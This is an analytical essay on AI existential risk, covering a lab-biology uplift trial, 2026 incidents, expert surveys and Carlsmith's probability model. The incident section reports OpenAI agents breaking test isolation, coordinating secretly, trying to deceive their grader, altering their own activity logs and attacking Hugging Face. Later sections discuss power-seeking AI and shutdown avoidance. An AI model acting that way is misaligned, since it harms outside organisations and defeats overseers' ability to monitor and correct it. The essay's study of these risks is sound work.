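The main measure was how many people finished the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be chance, but with so few successes, the trial could not detect even a fairly large effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

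Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. It suggests that models make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further through the work, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people with models came to think less of them as the weeks passed.

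Hong and colleagues conclude that strong scores on biology tests did not carry over to the laboratory. The pattern across tasks fits poorly with the explanation an advocate of embodiment could give, that written tests miss an experienced technician's tacit manual knowledge. Models helped most with growing cells, which is delicate manual work. In that task, 68.8 per cent of people with access to models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without. Models helped least with assembling DNA, where they often gave people wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Those are intellectual mistakes, and later models may make fewer of them.

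Lack of practice was not a complete barrier either. Nine beginners finished the core tasks without a teacher, and five of them did so without a language model. But they worked in a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to obtain.

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) puts even less trust in tacit knowledge as a safeguard, arguing that safety assessments that rely on it may create a false sense of security. Its case study is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. Building an explosive is different from making a virus, and one success doesn't show how many others failed. Still, the danger comes from the few most determined people, and a trial that averages over volunteer students can't measure what those few would achieve.

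### The incidents of 2026

All these tests measure what a model can do when asked. In July 2026, agents running OpenAI's models did serious damage that nobody had asked for when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another and from the internet. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* describes what the research groups METR and Redwood Research found when they investigated. About 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages and files through a channel OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents also worked on ways to deceive the program that graded their test, and found how to alter the records of their own activity.

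The investigators found no plan to harm anyone. OpenAI had accidentally set some unsolvable tasks, and the agents looked for ways round the rules. According to Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους*, a Greek news report, many agents wrote in their messages that attacking Hugging Face was outside the scope of the test, and nearly all of them took part anyway. OpenAI also found cheating in tests unrelated to hacking, including one involving a spreadsheet. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies how agents behave, took this as a sign that the problem may go deeper than one faulty test.

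Newsbeast mentions similar incidents with models from Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In August, AISI reported an incident of its own, in which agents in a cyber test went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several such incidents across the sector. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its work.

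OpenAI described the Hugging Face attack as a "warning shot". It then built a test in which models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. The improvement is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test around a known incident, and an agent might misbehave in a way that nobody has thought to test.

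The incidents are relevant to RAND's first requirement, that an AI must have the objective of causing extinction. These agents had no such objective, and the RAND team argues that none of its extinction scenarios could happen by accident. But the agents did coordinate, conceal their activity and harm an outside organisation while trying to pass a test. An AI can therefore hurt people without wanting to, although what these agents did was very far from killing anyone.

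### Are these ordinary security harms?

A sceptic can accept all these results and still argue that they concern computer security, not extinction. Criminals and governments were breaking into networks long before language models existed, and organisations usually recover. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* gives this view some support from defenders. After Zero Energy, Haigh advised British organisations to repair flaws within hours instead of days, take outdated systems offline, keep tested backups and watch for intruders. He acknowledged that none of this advice was new, and said that the tools needed to resist both conventional and AI-powered attacks already exist.

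The Jakarta Post reports that AI-assisted attackers have recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. These are serious crimes, but none threatens the survival of a country, let alone humanity.

This reply is persuasive about the present, but it will hold in future only if defenders keep up, and the available evidence on that is not reassuring. Between April and December, the best models progressed from a weakly defended network to a hardened one, and AISI sees no evidence that the acceleration will slow. An attack that costs $168 can also be repeated against thousands of organisations at once, whereas skilled human hackers are scarce. Whether many simultaneous break-ins could cause damage that a civilisation doesn't recover from depends on food, power and government, which a cyber range doesn't test.

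The sceptic has a better reply on the fourth step. The models that solved Zero Energy are general-purpose language models, not specialised hacking programs, and they also score highest on tests of mathematics and desktop work. Their skill at hacking may have come with broader ability. If so, the results are weaker evidence than they first appear that narrow systems can be dangerous. They are still good evidence that a system can acquire a dangerous ability without a body.

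### From test results to a probability

To turn any of these measurements into a probability of existential catastrophe, an analyst would have to estimate several further quantities. For a single threat, the calculation might look like this:

P(catastrophe) = P(A) × P(T | A) × P(D | A, T) × P(E | A, T, D)

where A means that a model has the dangerous ability, T that somebody (or the model itself) tries to use it for an attack large enough to matter, D that the defences fail, and E that the damage is existential and not merely terrible. The vertical bar means "given that".

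Capability tests mainly help estimate the first term. The incidents provide a little evidence about the second, since they show that agents sometimes attack without instructions, but not how often an agent or a person would attempt something on a catastrophic scale. Zero Energy had no human defenders, so it leaves most of the third term unmeasured. The last term depends on the kind of physical limits that RAND studied.

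If the first term is 1, because tests have shown the ability beyond doubt, and each of the other three is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, the product is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a billion. Even with perfect knowledge of what the model can do, the answer is uncertain by a factor of a million. The laboratory trial has the same problem. Its estimate of 1.4 is a ratio that should be multiplied by the chance of a successful biological attack, which nobody knows.

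Researchers have not agreed on how to fill in the missing terms, so step 5 of the objection is right about the final number but wrong about the parts. Vermeer doubts that extinction forecasts are much use to policymakers. He would rather reduce nuclear stockpiles, restrict the most potent greenhouse gases and improve pandemic surveillance, all of which would make people safer whether or not AI causes the danger. Thresholds also let a developer act without estimating the odds of human extinction. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development because the model had, or might have, a particular ability.

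## Estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe

Most of that calculation depends on things capability tests don't measure, so any estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe relies largely on judgement. Researchers have collected such judgements by asking thousands of people to each give a single number, having people who disagree debate one another, and breaking the question into steps.

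### What AI researchers answered

In its 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent, according to Portfolio. The question had no deadline and included outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

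AI Impacts gave this general version to some randomly chosen respondents. It asked others about catastrophes caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", or about the next 100 years only. The 2022 and 2023 figures come from Grace and colleagues' paper on the 2023 survey.

| Version of the question | 2022 median and mean | 2023 median and mean | 2024 median and mean |
|---|---|---|---|
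| Any AI advances, no deadline | 5%, 15.7% | 5%, 16.2% | 10%, 18.3% |
| Loss of control only, no deadline | 10%, 20.5% | 10%, 19.4% | – |
| Any AI advances, within 100 years | Not asked | 5%, 14.4% | – |

For 2024, Portfolio also gives a mean of 18.2 per cent across the 1,489 answers to all three versions. The means are well above the medians because a minority of respondents give very high answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) calculates that the middle 90 per cent of answers to the general question in 2023 ran from 0 to 70 per cent.

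The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but opinion probably changed much less. People tend to give round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent once half of them answer 10 or more. In 2023, between 41 and 51 per cent gave such an answer, depending on the version, and in 2024 the figure for all versions was 51 per cent. The mean for the general question rose by only two points.

The answers are also inconsistent. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more probable than all the ways together. Yet respondents gave it a higher probability in both years. The means differed by 3.2 percentage points in 2023, or about 2.7 standard errors, so the difference is probably not due to chance. Naming a specific cause may have made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

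In another question in the 2023 survey, respondents assumed that HLMI would exist and divided 100 per cent among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9 per cent. This was little more than half the mean for the general question, although assuming that HLMI exists should raise the figure. The mean was lower perhaps because respondents also had to assign probabilities to the other outcomes.

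Wording can have a far larger effect on people who don't work in AI. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI in different formats. Their answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude and were much lower when the question included the odds of some rare events for comparison. Grace and colleagues doubt that such examples would lower AI researchers' estimates as drastically, because researchers are more used to numbers and those who had thought more about the risk gave higher answers.

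AI Impacts found the same 5 per cent median in 2023 among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so people already worried about AI do not account for that figure. The choice of group can still make a large difference. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who had chosen to attend a public event about AI risk at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5 per cent on an adapted version of the question before the event began.

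### Estimates from people at AI companies

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that he described this as his personal view and considered the risk from current models low. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives his time frame correctly in the main text, but its summary says "this decade", which would leave about four years instead of ten.

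Other estimates from the same month are higher but answer different questions, so averaging the figures would be meaningless. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists about 50 per cent from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with no stated deadline. It also lists a reported 70 per cent within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown.

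Such interviews also do not show what most staff think. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, describes a series of interviews by Palisade Research, including one with Irving. Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety team members are over-represented.

### A tournament that rewarded persuasion

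The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, brought together superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Participants made forecasts alone, then worked in teams, where they explained their reasoning and tried to persuade one another. The tournament defined extinction as an event that left fewer than 5,000 people alive, a much narrower outcome than the one in the AI Impacts question.

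The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. Superforecasters have a better record of forecasting world events, but in Todd's comparison they underestimated AI progress by more than AI researchers did, so neither group is clearly more reliable on this question.

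The institute then studied why the two sides disagreed. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), it recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and had them spend weeks discussing the question. By the end, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, about 170 times the sceptics' median of 0.12 per cent. Neither side had moved much towards the other.

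Both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important cognitive work. They disagreed mainly about what would happen afterwards and how much evidence anyone needs before taking a prediction of catastrophe seriously, and less about when powerful AI would arrive.

The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was an independent evaluator concluding that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected that learning whether this had happened would narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. With 22 participants, the study can't show how common these views are, but it suggests that capability tests alone won't produce agreement.

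### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) makes its reasoning easier to inspect by giving each step of an argument a separate probability, assuming that all the earlier steps have happened. The argument concerns AI that makes and carries out plans, understands how gaining power over people would affect the world, and outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy or persuasion.

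| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
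| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent, and said he would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't follow these exact steps. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. He called the original numbers unstable because his central estimate moved between about 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. When he entered low and high values for the steps, the total ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent.

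Multiplying many steps can push an estimate down artificially. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, and six steps at 80 per cent each give only 26 per cent. When judging later steps, they may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier ones have happened. If AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, for example, people's defences have failed badly at least once. Carlsmith checked his answer with a three-step version (65, 35 and 20 per cent), which gives 4.6 per cent. He was used to thinking in six steps by then, so the agreement between the two estimates is only weak confirmation.

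Other doubts point in the opposite direction. Carlsmith suspects that detailed visions of the future like this one usually turn out wrong, and notes that most people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it. The 2023 survey also gives some reason to question the fourth step. Respondents estimated the chance that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits, and "take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median estimate below 50%.

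### Changing the date of advanced AI

The timeline enters Carlsmith's calculation only in the first step. The other five multiply to 7.9 per cent, so the total is

P = 0.079 × f

where f is the chance that such AI is feasible by 2070. Someone who puts f at 10 per cent gets a risk of 0.8 per cent, and someone who is certain gets 7.9 per cent. Even complete confidence that the technology is coming adds less than three points to Carlsmith's original figure.

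The next table varies the third, fourth and fifth steps as well. The optimistic column sets them at 20, 40 and 20 per cent, and the pessimistic column at 70, 90 and 75 per cent. These are illustrative values, not Carlsmith's.

| Chance that such AI is feasible by 2070 | Optimistic about later steps | Carlsmith's values | Pessimistic about later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
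| 65% | 0.8% | 5.1% | 23% |
| 100% | 1.2% | 7.9% | 36% |

A person who thinks the technology will probably not arrive by 2070 can therefore estimate three times as much risk as a person who is sure it will. Moving down a column changes the estimate tenfold, while moving across a row changes it about thirtyfold. Better forecasts of AGI would improve the estimate but would not reduce the larger source of disagreement.

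Carlsmith's definition doesn't require a body or superiority in every field, so a model's lack of a body is not enough on its own to reject the first step. Physical limits matter more in the fifth step. Carlsmith says an AI's ability to keep power would depend partly on robots, automated factories and how easily it could pay, deceive or threaten people into doing its work. A sceptic who lowers the fifth probability from 40 to 10 per cent because of these limits would get a total of 1.3 per cent.

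### The case against using these numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that none of the usual ways of justifying a probability works for existential risk from AI.

Nobody has a reference class for AI comparable to the similar houses whose fires an insurer can count. One could choose new technologies, none of which has caused human extinction, or cases in which a more intelligent species came to dominate others. These classes point to very different answers, and there is no rule for choosing between them. Carlsmith finds the second comparison suggestive but weak. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but do not control the fate of mice, and chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can shape the AI they build.

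A tested theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a large asteroid because they can observe asteroids and calculate their orbits. No similar theory connects the design of an AI system to the chance that it takes control. Carlsmith divides the question into six steps, but the probability he assigns to each step is still a judgement.

Success at ordinary predictions gives little reason to trust a forecaster's judgement about rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster always puts the chance of a particular kind of disaster at 1 per cent and another always puts it at 0.1 per cent. The chance of seeing no disaster in 100 independent opportunities is 37 per cent if the first is right and 90 per cent if the second is. A hundred cases without a disaster would therefore favour the second forecaster by only about two and a half to one, and forecasts of human extinction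 cannot be checked against even two such cases.

Agreement between estimates cannot replace a track record, because people may be repeating one another. Kauk asked 241 language models the general survey question and got a median of 10 per cent, with the middle 90 per cent of models between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. He thinks their answers probably reflected published polls and other human writing. People who have read that experts put the risk at 10 per cent may also be repeating that figure.

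IBTimes' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, as saying that "nobody knows how to estimate" the risk, but that a 10 per cent chance within a decade seems "not an unreasonable estimate". If nobody knows how to estimate the risk, 1 per cent or 30 per cent may be just as reasonable.

### What a decision needs

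Carlsmith accepts that forecasting events decades away is very hard, but replies that people bet on the future through their actions, whether or not they write down a forecast. A government that leaves AI unregulated is betting that the risk is small or that regulation would not reduce it enough to be worthwhile. AI Impacts defends its surveys with the same argument, and adds that they refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

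This reply shows that decisions involve judgements about risk, but it doesn't show that the published numbers are good ones. Sometimes a rough range is enough. Suppose a precaution would cut the risk by a tenth, and costs one ten-thousandth as much as the catastrophe would destroy. It is worth taking if

0.1 × p > 0.0001

that is, if the probability p is above 0.1 per cent. The sceptics in the follow-up study, at 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group, at 20 per cent, should both accept it. If the precaution costs ten times as much, the threshold rises to 1 per cent and the two groups part ways. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly object that the figure of a tenth is another guess. They prefer policies that would be helpful even if the existential risk turned out to be negligible, which is close to Vermeer's advice on nuclear weapons and pandemics.

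Another reply is that if there is no sound basis for 10 per cent, there is none for a figure near zero either, and a person who ignores the risk is acting as though it were near zero. This is a good answer to anyone who treats an unmeasured risk as negligible, but it gives no reason to choose 10 per cent over 0.1 per cent. Even the method used to combine two opinions can determine the result. The ordinary average of 0.12 and 20 per cent is about 10 per cent, while their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 1.5 per cent.

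### A distant risk and an unmeasurable one

Let F(T) be the chance that sufficiently powerful AI exists by year T, and r the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe if it does. If r is the same whenever the AI arrives, and any catastrophe follows soon afterwards, the probability of catastrophe by year T is

P(T) = r × F(T)

The LEAP experts' answers imply chances of AGI of about 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 80 per cent by 2100. Multiplying these by 7.9 per cent, the value of r from Carlsmith's last five steps, gives a risk of 1.6 per cent by 2039, 3.2 per cent by 2050 and 6.3 per cent by 2100. LEAP and Carlsmith define the technology differently, so this is only an illustration. Later dates for AGI lower the risk by any given year without changing r. A sceptic who is confident that AGI is more than a century away can reasonably put the risk of an AGI catastrophe by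 2050 close to zero, which is itself a fairly precise estimate of the risk.

The follow-up to the tournament suggests that some of the disagreement is about timing. Participants also estimated the probability of a wider set of outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, a large fall in population and very low well-being. The sceptics gave a median of 30 per cent and the concerned group 40 per cent. The wider definition explains some of this convergence, but the sceptics, who saw almost no existential risk this century, still assigned a substantial probability to severe harm later.

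A distant date does make r harder to estimate. Carlsmith notes that timelines affect how much we can learn about future risks from today's systems. If AGI arrives in 2030 as an improved language model, current tests of deception and hacking are being run on an early version of the dangerous system. Those tests may provide almost no evidence about an AGI that arrives in 2090 from a design nobody has thought of yet, and LeCun's comparison with regulating aviation before modern aeroplanes fits that case much better.

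r could also change during a long wait. Researchers would have more time to learn how to control such systems, which would lower r. But by 2090, a hostile AI might be able to take over millions of capable robots and would then no longer need people to keep its power stations running, which would raise r.
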